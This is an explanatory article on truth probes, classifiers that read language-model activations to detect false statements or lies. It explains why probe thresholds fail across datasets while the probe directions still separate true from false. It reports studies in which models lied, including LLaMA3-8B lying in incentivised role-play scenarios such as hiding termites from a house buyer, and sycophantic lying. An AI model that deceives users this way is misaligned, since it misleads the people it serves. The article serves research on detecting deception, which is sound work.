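# Decision thresholds, class balance and the choice of metric when truth probes are tested across datasets

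## What is a truth probe, and how is it scored on a dataset it was not trained on?

A truth probe is a classifier, usually linear, that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes to learn whether a model contains information about a statement's truth that its written output may not reveal, and some hope to turn them into lie detectors. But a probe can succeed on its training data by picking up a feature that just happens to correlate with truth in that data. So researchers train it on one dataset, the source, and test it on a different one, the target.

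A researcher might train a probe on true and false sentences of the form "The city of X is in Y" (Paris and France, or Zagreb and Japan), then apply it, unchanged, to sentences of the form "The Spanish word X means Y". Knowing where cities are doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. If the probe still separates true sentences from false ones, the model's activations must have something in common across the two topics, and truth is the obvious candidate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built both of these datasets and argued from tests of this kind that language models have a truth direction, a vector in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

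### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Probes usually take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

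One sentence therefore yields many vectors, and the researcher has to choose among them. Most papers use the vector at the final token, the full stop, because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, and the full stop comes after the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark checked this choice by patching, which means copying activations from one input into the model's run on another and measuring how the output changes. In the versions of LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, information about the whole statement collected at the closing punctuation. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it did so for the city sentences but not for the Spanish ones.

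A linear probe turns the chosen vector x into a single number, the score:

s = w · x + b

Here w is a vector as long as x, b is a single number called the bias, and the dot product w · x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Suppose a toy model had only two numbers per activation, with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. A statement with activation (3, 1.5) would score 6 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 2. The classifier labels a statement true if its score exceeds a threshold, commonly zero. With a threshold of zero, it would label this statement true.

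The direction w determines how the statements rank by score. The bias adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change that ranking. The threshold splits the ranked list in two. Raising the threshold by one has the same effect as lowering the bias by one, and a probe "without a bias" still has a threshold, set at zero. Many papers also pass the score through the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability. For example, a score of 2 becomes 0.88. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, so a probability threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a score threshold of zero.

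### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression fits w to bring σ(s) close to 1 for the true training statements and close to 0 for the false ones. It does this by minimising a total penalty, to which each true statement adds −log σ(s) and each false statement adds −log(1 − σ(s)). With a score of 2, a true statement adds 0.13 to the penalty and a false one adds 2.13. Marks and Tegmark fix the bias at zero and centre the activations by subtracting a mean, as do Poulis and colleagues. Marks and Tegmark also point to a weakness of the method. The activations may vary with a second feature, such as how well known a city is, whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the interference. The tilt helps on the source dataset, but w no longer points along the direction in which the model encodes truth.

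The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean, involves no search at all. It averages the activations of the true training statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

If the true statements of the toy model average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 2), then θ = (2, −1), the direction used above. The midpoint of the two averages is (2, 1.5), and its dot product with θ is 2.5, so a bias of −2.5 gives the midpoint a score of zero. A variant multiplies θ by the inverse of Σ, the covariance of the activations within the two classes. This corrects for interfering features much as logistic regression does. Marks and Tegmark prove that the corrected direction matches the logistic regression direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data are unlimited.

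They use the corrected version when they test a mass-mean probe on held-out statements from its own dataset, and the plain version on every other dataset, so part of the gap between the two results may come from the change of formula. In transfer, the mass-mean probe did worse than logistic regression on the 7B model and about equally well on the larger ones. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with linear discriminant analysis, a classical technique that also corrects for covariance, and chose logistic regression because of its performance across datasets.

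### The transfer grid

Papers on truth probes usually present their transfer tests as a grid, with training sets along one axis and test sets along the other. Each cell holds the result of one probe on one dataset. Cells on the diagonal, where a probe is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, use statements held back from training. Marks and Tegmark train on a random 80% of a dataset, test on the other 20% for the diagonal, and use the whole of every other dataset for the remaining cells.

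Much of their grid comes from templated datasets, in which a program fills the blanks of a fixed sentence:

| Dataset | Template | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | 1,496 |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | 1,496 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | 354 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word '[word]' does not mean '[English word]'. | 354 |
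| larger_than | x is larger than y. | 1,980 |
| smaller_than | x is smaller than y. | 1,980 |

Each of these datasets has roughly equal numbers of true and false statements. The cities all have more than 500,000 inhabitants, and each appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs among the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words. The number comparisons use fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. The grid also includes city statements combined with "and" or "or", and three messier collections of claims from other researchers.

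The negated datasets make the test much harder than a change of topic does. Every city-country pair in cities also appears in neg_cities, with "not" added to the statement and the label reversed. A probe that had learned to detect only whether a city and a country belong together would score perfectly on cities and get every statement in neg_cities wrong. The two comparison datasets also have opposite labels for the same pairs.

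Marks and Tegmark print averages over test sets in their main text and leave the single cells to an appendix. Averages can mislead badly here, since a cell of 0.97 and a cell of 0.07 average to 0.52, about what guessing would give. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists four of the single cells for the mass-mean probe. Beside them he puts the accuracy of a classifier that works from the words and letter sequences of the sentences alone, with no language model involved:

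| Source → target | 13B probe | 70B probe | Wording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| larger_than + smaller_than → sp_en_trans | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| cities + neg_cities → neg_sp_en_trans | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| cities → neg_cities | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| larger_than → smaller_than | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

In the top row, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classifies Spanish translations almost perfectly, even though the wording gives no help there. The bottom row is a reason to be cautious about the diagonal. Garg finds that the wording-only classifier reaches 0.99 on held-out larger_than statements, presumably because a sentence that opens with a number in the nineties is nearly always true there. A high diagonal cell for larger_than is therefore weak evidence of a truth direction. On smaller_than, the same cues always give the wrong answer, and the 13B probe is wrong almost as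 often.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a direction learned from a single dataset mixes truth with features that correlate with truth only in that dataset, and that training on statements together with their opposites partly removes those features. The two upper rows, where the source dataset contains both statements and their opposites, are consistent with this explanation.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on the negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on the affirmative statements but ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, with false statements above true ones. Probes trained on the middle layers transferred well. Grids computed at different layers can therefore lead to different conclusions.

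### Five measures on eight statements

The number in a cell can be any of several measures. The table below gives eight statements in the style of sp_en_trans, five true and three false, with scores invented for illustration. The threshold is zero.

| Statement | Label | Score | Output at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 'perro' means 'dog' | true | 3.1 | true |
| 'carne' means 'meat' | true | 2.4 | true |
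| 'agua' means 'water' | true | 1.8 | true |
| 'imaginar' means 'to imagine' | true | 1.2 | true |
| 'silla' means 'neighbor' | false | 0.9 | true |
| 'libro' means 'book' | true | 0.6 | true |
| 'fruta' means 'goat' | false | 0.3 | true |
| 'nariz' means 'giraffe' | false | −0.7 | false |

*Accuracy* is the share of statements that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier gets the five true statements and "giraffe" right, so its accuracy is 6/8 = 0.75. Labeling every statement true would give 5/8 = 0.625.

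The *true-positive rate* is the share of true statements that the probe classifies as true, here 5/5 = 1. The *true-negative rate* is the share of false statements that it classifies as false, here 1/3 = 0.33. Together, the two rates show that both errors are on false statements, which the accuracy alone does not show.

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of these two rates, (1 + 0.33)/2 = 0.67. It gives the three false statements together as much weight as the five true ones. A probe that always answers "true" scores 0.5, whatever the proportion of true statements.

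*AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Five true and three false statements form 15 pairs. The four highest-scoring true statements each score above all three false ones, so 12 pairs are in the right order. "Book", at 0.6, scores above "goat" and "giraffe" but below "neighbor", which adds two more. AUROC is therefore 14/15, or about 0.93, and calculating it requires no threshold. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed order would give 0.

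So the same probe scores 0.75, 0.67 or 0.93 on the same statements, and published grids differ in which kind of score they use. Marks and Tegmark report accuracy, while Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues report AUROC. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models (2025)* uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, a correlation between predicted and actual labels that runs from −1 to 1. With two classes and the eight statements above, it is 0.49. That paper's average of 0.896 with city locations as the target is therefore on a different, stricter scale than an accuracy of 0.896.

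Papers also use different standards for successful generalisation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth (2025)* counts a probe trained on affirmative statements as generalising to their negations if its AUROC exceeds 0.5. This very low standard rules out a reversed direction, but a probe at 0.55 would pass. Ying and colleagues describe roughly that level as almost complete failure when they test their probes on sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user.

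### A direction that transfers, or a classifier that transfers

A high score in a cell might support the claim that the direction carries over, meaning that true statements in the target dataset still score higher than false ones along the w learned from the source. This is the claim that matters to someone asking how a model represents truth. A high score might also support the claim that the whole classifier carries over, with its threshold still in the right place. Someone who wants to run a lie detector on unfamiliar text, without labels to adjust it, needs this stronger claim to hold.

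AUROC measures only the direction. The direction orders the eight statements almost perfectly, but the classifier accepts two of the three false ones. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.5 would reject "goat" as well and raise accuracy from 6/8 to 7/8, while AUROC would stay at 14/15.

High accuracy on an evenly mixed target is stronger evidence. With half the statements true, an accuracy of 0.97 requires the true-positive and true-negative rates to be at least 0.94 each. AUROC must be at least the product of these rates, because every true statement above the threshold is ranked correctly against every false one below it. That product is also at least 0.94. The 0.97 on Spanish translations is therefore evidence that the direction separates true statements from false ones, and that the threshold, which Marks and Tegmark's centring of the data helps to set, is well placed.

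Low accuracy is harder to interpret. The 0.07 from larger_than to smaller_than on the 13B model means that the probe separates the statements well but the wrong way round, so swapping its two answers would give 0.93. The 0.37 from cities to neg_cities on the 70B model also points to more than a badly placed threshold. Labelling everything true would have given 0.50, so 0.37 means that false statements passed the threshold more often than true ones, by 26 percentage points. But an accuracy of 0.55, the 70B result from larger_than to smaller_than, could come from a direction that orders the new statements almost at random. It could also come from an excellent direction with nearly all the scores on one side of the threshold, so that 100% of the true statements but only 10% of the false ones get the right label. Centring makes the second explanation less likely here, but the accuracy alone cannot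 rule it out.

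## Why can a threshold fail on new data when the direction still separates true from false?

A classifier can rank every true statement in a new dataset above every false one and still put many statements on the wrong side of its threshold. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) tested a classifier on the city sentences after fitting it to statements about other topics, such as chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors. It misclassified about 200 of the 1,496 sentences, all of them false statements that it called true. Yet the true and false sentences separated perfectly along its truth direction, with an AUROC of 1.0.

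### Splitting the score into its parts

Take any dataset of true and false statements. Let m be the point halfway between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones, and let t be half the difference between those two averages. Every activation then has the form

x = m + τt + r

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The remainder r differs from statement to statement and averages to zero within each class. Any labelled dataset fits this form, so the formula assumes nothing about how the model represents truth. If half the statements are true, m is also the mean activation of the dataset. With an uneven mix, the mean lies closer to the larger class.

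Applying the probe to x gives

s = (w · m + b) + τ(w · t) + w · r

The bracket has the same value for every statement in the dataset. The middle term puts true statements on one side of that value and false ones on the other, and the last term scatters them. When the classes in the source dataset are equal in number and similar in spread, fitting puts the threshold about midway between them, which means that b is close to −w · m for the source. On the target dataset the bracket no longer cancels. What remains is the offset:

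c = w · (m_target − m_source)

The offset adds to true and false scores alike, so, like a change of bias, it leaves their ranking as it was.

In the toy model with w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5, the averages of the true and the false statements, (3, 1) and (1, 2), score 2.5 and −2.5. Suppose both averages shift by (1, −1) in a new dataset, to (4, 0) and (2, 1). They now score 5.5 and 0.5, an offset of 3, so even the average false statement passes the threshold. A shift of (2, 4) is more than three times as long, but it leaves the scores at 2.5 and −2.5 because it is perpendicular to w.

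So two datasets can lie far apart in activation space without any offset along w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a shift in a random direction typically has a component along w of only about 1/64 of the shift's length. An offset matters only if the difference between the datasets is large or overlaps with w more than chance would predict. The difference can be large. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, two directions accounted for about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, but for more than 60% of the variance that remained after Bürger and colleagues removed dataset means and averaged within each class.

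### How much accuracy an offset costs

Suppose that on the source dataset the scores of true statements follow a normal distribution centred on +1.5, and those of false statements one centred on −1.5. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. On a target dataset with offset c, the share of true statements above the threshold is Φ(1.5 + c), and the share of false statements below it is Φ(1.5 − c). With equal numbers of each,

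accuracy = ½[Φ(1.5 + c) + Φ(1.5 − c)]

| Offset c | True statements called true | False statements called false | Source-threshold accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.691 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.067 | 0.53 | 0.98 |

A small positive offset lowers accuracy only slightly, because fewer errors on true statements partly make up for the extra errors on false ones. Accuracy falls fastest around c = 1.5, where the average score of false statements equals the threshold. A negative offset of the same size lowers accuracy equally, but the extra errors are on true statements.

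In this model, an offset can lower accuracy towards 0.5 but never below it, because the share of true statements that pass the threshold is always at least as large as the share of false ones. An offset alone therefore cannot explain the accuracy of 0.07 on the 13B model when the probe is trained on larger_than and tested on smaller_than.

A classifier can tolerate a larger offset when the classes are better separated. With the classes at +5 and −5, an offset of 3 lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. But an offset of 7 would still reduce accuracy to 0.51, while AUROC would stay at practically 1.

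The constant AUROC follows from a short calculation. Draw one true and one false statement at random and subtract the second score from the first. On average the difference is (1.5 + c) − (−1.5 + c) = 3, so c cancels. The variances of the two scores add up to 2, and the true statement therefore wins with probability Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the general form of this textbook result for a linear probe:

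AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), with SNR = w · δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Here δ is the difference between the two class averages in the target dataset (2t in the notation above), and Σ is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the distance between the classes along w in units of their typical spread. It does not depend on where the dataset as a whole lies. The proof also allows the two classes to have different spreads.

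They tested three language models on datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, to check whether real probe scores are close enough to normally distributed for the formula to be useful. Skewness, which measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution, was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, was within ±1 of the normal value in 79%. Most of the extreme kurtosis values came from one dataset of sycophantic lying. The AUROCs they measured were close to the curve the formula predicts, with no parameter adjusted to fit. The cancellation of c doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions, although the accuracies in the table do.

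### What moves a dataset's mean

Anything that the statements in one dataset share, and those in another lack, can contribute to an offset. Sentences in the cities dataset differ only in the names of a city and a country. The rest of the wording adds roughly the same amount to every score, and the bias b cancels it. Suppose this amount is 40, so b is near −40. If the wording of the Spanish sentences adds 43, every one of them will score 3 too high. The amount has changed by less than 8%, but in the model above, accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.53. This problem can't be detected from the city sentences alone, because a bias of −40 fits them equally well whatever the Spanish wording adds.

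Measurements of where dataset means fall along a truth direction are hard to find. The closest ones compare affirmative and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues projected both kinds onto a direction that separates true from false in each, and observed that the two kinds need slightly different biases. To allow for this, their classifier uses logistic regression to find a polarity direction, which points from negated to affirmative statements. It then projects each activation onto the truth and polarity directions and fits a second logistic regression to the two projections. In effect, the threshold on the truth score depends on the polarity score.

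This classifier made the 200 errors on the city sentences even though it already corrects for polarity, so something else about those sentences, presumably their topic or template, must have shifted their scores. The same kind of error occurred on the negated city sentences and the negated Spanish ones. When ordinary logistic regression failed, the bias was less often at fault and the direction more often. Bürger and colleagues suspect that this is because logistic regression learns the direction and the bias together, while their method learns the direction first. They think learning the direction separately makes it generalise better but makes a good bias harder to find.

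Training on several datasets at once does not remove the problem, because the probe still uses a single threshold for all of them. If two datasets in the normal model have ideal thresholds 1 apart, the best compromise is halfway between them. This threshold is 0.5 from each ideal and gives an accuracy of 0.91 on both datasets. If the ideal thresholds are 3 apart, accuracy at the halfway threshold falls to 0.75 on both, even though the direction works equally well on each.

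The final token can also matter, since probes usually take their input from the activation there. When Marks and Tegmark used the last token of the statement instead of the full stop, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected the identity of that token. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. Taking the activation at the full stop avoids this problem as long as every input ends in one.

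Prompts often end in different tokens. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, which end in a full stop, with a template that asks whether the statement is correct and ends in "Answer:". As a check, they replaced the colon with a full stop and found that their results held in the layers where truth directions emerge. But those results were AUROCs and angles between probe directions, and adding the same offset to every score changes neither. The check therefore supports their conclusions about directions but doesn't show whether a threshold fitted with one final token would work with the other.

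Statement length also varies between datasets. The simplest task of Poulis and colleagues names one city and one country, while the hardest counting task lists six cities and involves two countries. They acknowledge that harder statements are longer by construction and that they cannot rule out an effect of length. Even a change of content within one template may be enough to produce an offset. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-13B represents the size of numbers linearly, and they used only numbers above fifty, partly because size dominated their plots when the range was wider. A set of comparisons between small numbers would probably have a different mean from larger_than, even with the same wording. Whether that produced an offset would depend on the angle between the size direction and w.

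Centring each dataset on its own mean removes the offset c if half the statements in each are true, because both midpoints then move to zero. Marks and Tegmark say they centre because they are interested in directions. Subtracting the source mean from the target activations leaves the offset unchanged, because it is equivalent to using a bias of −w · m_source.

### Other ways in which the scores can change

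An offset shifts both classes by the same amount. The classes can also move closer to each other (lost separation), one can spread out more than the other (unequal spread), or they can swap places (reversal). The table shows the effect of each change in the normal model, with equal numbers of true and false statements. "Resetting" means choosing the best threshold for the target while still calling the higher scores true.

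| Change on the target | True scores: mean (SD) | False scores: mean (SD) | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 | Best accuracy after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 (1) | −1.5 (1) | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Offset of 1.8 | 3.3 (1) | 0.3 (1) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Lost separation | 0.5 (1) | −0.5 (1) | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Unequal spread | 1.5 (0.5) | −1.5 (1.32) | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
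| Reversal | −1.5 (1) | 1.5 (1) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.50 |

**Lost separation.** The offset and the lost separation in the table both give an accuracy of 0.69. Resetting the threshold fully corrects the offset but doesn't help with the lost separation, because the classes overlap and zero is already the best threshold.

Poulis and colleagues report a clear case of lost separation at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country, and tested it on counts over five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. If the scores are normal with equal spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(SNR/2), which is about 0.55 for the first probe and 0.74 for the second. No threshold would get the first probe much beyond guessing. Separation is weak partly because true and false statements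 are less distinct in the activations for the five-city task, where even the second probe falls well short of the near-perfect results on simple city sentences. The further drop from 0.82 to 0.57 comes from using the wrong direction. Bürger and colleagues also found lost separation in their own classifier, on statements about where inventors lived.

**Unequal spread.** In the table, the true scores have a variance of 0.25 and the false ones 1.75. These still average 1, so AUROC does not change. Accuracy at the old threshold rises slightly, but about 13% of false statements now pass, up from 7%, while almost no true statements fail. A threshold chosen to let through at most 7% of falsehoods would therefore no longer do so. The best threshold for accuracy has moved to about 0.48, even though neither class average has changed, and switching to it raises accuracy by two percentage points.

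Moving the threshold would recover almost nothing if the false statements spread out and the true ones kept their original spread. With standard deviations of 2 for false statements and 1 for true ones, AUROC drops to 0.91 and accuracy to 0.85, and the best threshold is only 0.08 above the old one. The loss comes from the overlap between the classes. This could happen, for instance, if the target dataset's false statements were wrong in more varied ways than the source's.

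**Reversal.** When true statements score lower than false ones, no threshold helps a classifier that calls high scores true. It can do no better than giving every statement the same answer, which is right half the time. Calling low scores true instead would restore the full 0.93, but nobody can know to do this without some labels from the target or other information about it.

Bürger and colleagues offer an account of how negation produces reversals. They approximate the activation of a statement as

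a = μ + τt_G + τp t_P

where μ is the mean of the statement's dataset and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated statements. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Compared with the decomposition above, this adds an assumption: t takes only two values, t_G + t_P for every affirmative dataset and t_G − t_P for every negated one.

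Let g = w · t_G and q = w · t_P. Each class then lies g + q from the midpoint on affirmative statements and g − q on negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can reach a distance of 1.5 by many combinations of the two:

| g | q | Distance, affirmative | Distance, negated | AUROC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.08 |

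All three probes look identical on the source dataset. On negated statements, one still works, one gives no information and one reverses the answers. Lost separation and reversal are therefore different degrees of the same problem, at least for negation. In both cases, w contains too much of a feature whose relation to truth does not carry over to the new data.

Observations inside the models fit this explanation. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark saw cities and neg_cities separate along opposite directions. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and eventually they lined up. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, in the range where city probes rank negated statements backwards, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33,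 and by the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P.

The identity of the polarity-sensitive feature is less certain. Marks and Tegmark propose that it represents something like "close association" between a city and its country. They also measured how the log probability of a sentence correlates with its truth. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation is 0.85 for city sentences and −0.63 for their negations. For the Spanish sentences, it is 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that relied on text probability would therefore do well on the affirmative datasets and tend to swap true and false on the negated ones. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did perform worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

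Reversals also occur without negation, and they can be partial. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on what they call expectation-inverted lying and tested it on statements covering five types of truth, including empirical and logical truth. AUROC was about 0.28. Under the normal model with equal spread, the average true statement would then score 0.8 standard deviations below the average false one. Even with the probe's answers swapped and the best threshold, accuracy would be only about 0.66.

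A single target dataset can show several of these changes at once. Suppose the class means move closer together, to +0.5 and −0.5, and then both shift up by 1.5. True statements now average 2 and false ones 1, and accuracy at the old threshold is 0.57. Resetting the threshold raises accuracy to 0.69, which recovers about a third of the loss from 0.93. Recovering the rest would require a different direction.

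## How far have thresholds moved between real datasets?

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a truth probe on templated statements and then applied it to sentences that a language model had written. Its accuracy was about 62% at the usual threshold of 0.5 and about 71% at a threshold of about 0.87, which they chose using some of the new sentences. Such measurements are still rare. Many papers report only AUROC or only accuracy, so readers can't tell an offset from a worse ranking. When a paper reports both, the normal model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed.

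### Sentences that the model wrote itself

Azaria and Mitchell's training set contains 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they filled sentence templates with values from a table, and made false statements by taking a value from a different row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it has no single truth direction. But like logistic regression, it passes its final score through the logistic function, and all its scores can shift together as a linear probe's can.

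For the new dataset, they gave OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 6.7 billion parameters, a true statement and had it generate the next sentence, taking the most probable word at each step. They discarded sentences that stated no fact and kept 245. Three people checked these on the web and agreed on nearly all of them. By majority vote, 48.6% were true, so always answering "false" would have given an accuracy of 0.51, and the class mix has little influence here.

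Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on five layers of OPT-6.7b and, for comparison, on the sentence representations of BERT, an older language model. They chose a threshold using 30% of the generated sentences, about 74, and tested it on the rest. The unseen-topics column gives the average accuracy on a topic left out of training, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Layer | Unseen topics: accuracy | Generated: accuracy at 0.5 | Generated: AUROC | Fitted threshold | Generated: accuracy at fitted threshold |
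|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 20th | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 24th | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 28th | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Last | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| BERT | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

The new threshold raised accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points in every row. With about 171 test sentences, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so small differences between layers mean little. But all six thresholds moved a long way in the same direction. A threshold of 0.87 corresponds to a score of 1.9, while a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.

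At the original threshold, the probe classified about 70% of the generated sentences as true. If this figure holds for the last layer, where accuracy was 0.62, the probe classified about 83% of the true sentences and 58% of the false ones as true. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that the probe might classify any plausible sentence as true. OPT-6.7b generated the most likely word at each step, so even its false sentences tend to be plausible, whereas a sentence with a random atomic number is not.

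Their figures allow a rough test of this idea. On unseen topics, the last-layer probe had an accuracy of 0.645. If its errors fell equally on both classes, it accepted 64.5% of the true statements and 35.5% of the false ones. If plausibility then raised the scores of false sentences only, the probe would have to accept about 75% of them to accept 70% of all the generated sentences. That is more than the 64.5% of true sentences it would accept. Accuracy would fall to 0.44, far below the observed 0.62.

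Suppose instead that the scores of true and false sentences rose equally. In the normal model, an offset of 0.57 standard deviations makes 70% of the sentences score above the threshold and gives an accuracy of 0.62, which matches both observations. The AUROC also fits, because the ranking seems to have been no worse than on unseen topics. An accuracy of 0.645 at a well-placed threshold corresponds to an AUROC of 0.70, and the AUROC on the generated sentences was 0.76.

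A plain offset therefore explains the last layer's result well. Plausibility could be the cause of that offset, but only if it raised the scores of true and false sentences about equally. The BERT probe had the highest fitted threshold, 0.94, although it barely separated true from false on either kind of data. Its scores presumably responded to the wording of the generated sentences, which was much freer than that of the templates, and the OPT probes' scores may have done the same. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that errors on unseen topics were split equally, because Azaria and Mitchell do not report the split.

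An offset explains less of the loss at the 20th layer, which gave the best accuracy on unseen topics. Accuracy there fell from 0.71 to 0.60, and the new threshold raised it only to 0.66. About half the loss remained, so the probe's ranking of the sentences probably got worse too.

Generated sentences can also be hard to classify for a probe trained on them. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something* (2025) trained and tested the same kind of classifier on sentences that a language model had generated from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Accuracy was low because the probe did not separate true sentences from false ones very well, and optimising the threshold brought no significant improvement. There was little reason to expect an offset, since the training and test sentences came from the same procedure.

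### Affirmative and negated statements on the same axis

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD ("Training of Truth and Polarity Direction"), to deal with a threshold that moves. It adjusts its threshold for polarity but still accepted about 200 false city sentences. Along the general truth direction t_G, true and false statements separate with an AUROC of 0.98, even when the test pools affirmative and negated statements.

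Bürger and colleagues justify the adjustment with a plot but don't say how far apart the best thresholds for the two polarities are. The pooled AUROC suggests that the distance is small compared with the gap between true and false statements. A pooled AUROC also compares true statements of one polarity with false statements of the other, so a large shift between the polarities would have lowered it.

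The mass-mean probe gives a rough idea of how much using a single threshold reduces accuracy. The method produces a direction but no bias, so Bürger and colleagues had to add one for a fair comparison. They projected the training activations onto the mass-mean direction and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting number for each statement. They fitted this and the other classifiers without the test topic, so all the accuracies below are source-threshold accuracies.

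| Classifier | Unseen topics | Lies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Mass-mean with fitted bias | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

Contrast-consistent search learns from pairs of opposite statements without truth labels. The ± figures are standard deviations over training runs on different random samples. On unseen topics, the mass-mean probe came within 2 percentage points of TTPD, and some of that gap may arise because its direction differs from TTPD's. Ignoring polarity therefore reduced performance only slightly, at least on these datasets.

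A change of topic could shift the threshold further. The 200 errors on the city sentences were about 27% of the false ones and reduced accuracy to about 0.87. In the normal model, the threshold was therefore 0.6 standard deviations above the average false sentence. An AUROC that rounds to 1.00 requires the two averages to be at least 3.6 standard deviations apart, so the threshold should have been at least 1.8 above the false average. The offset was therefore at least 1.2 standard deviations, about twice the estimate for the generated sentences of OPT-6.7b. Bürger and colleagues subtract each topic's mean when they learn t_G, but TTPD classifies new statements without this correction, so it is not protected against such a shift.

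The lies in the last column are much less like the training data. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. Each of the 26 scenarios had one version with an incentive to lie and one without, and the model gave four replies to each version. One of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers. TTPD separated these two groups with an AUROC of about 1.00 but misclassified about eight replies, six to eight of them lies. As with the city sentences, the scores were too high for the threshold, and resetting it should remove nearly all the errors.

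Logistic regression failed for a different reason. It misclassified about 22 replies, 16 of them lies, so its threshold may also have been somewhat too low. But its AUROC was only about 0.86, which in the normal model limits accuracy to about 0.78. It already reached 0.79, so a new threshold would have helped very little. Its accuracy on unseen topics was slightly higher than TTPD's and so did not predict this failure.

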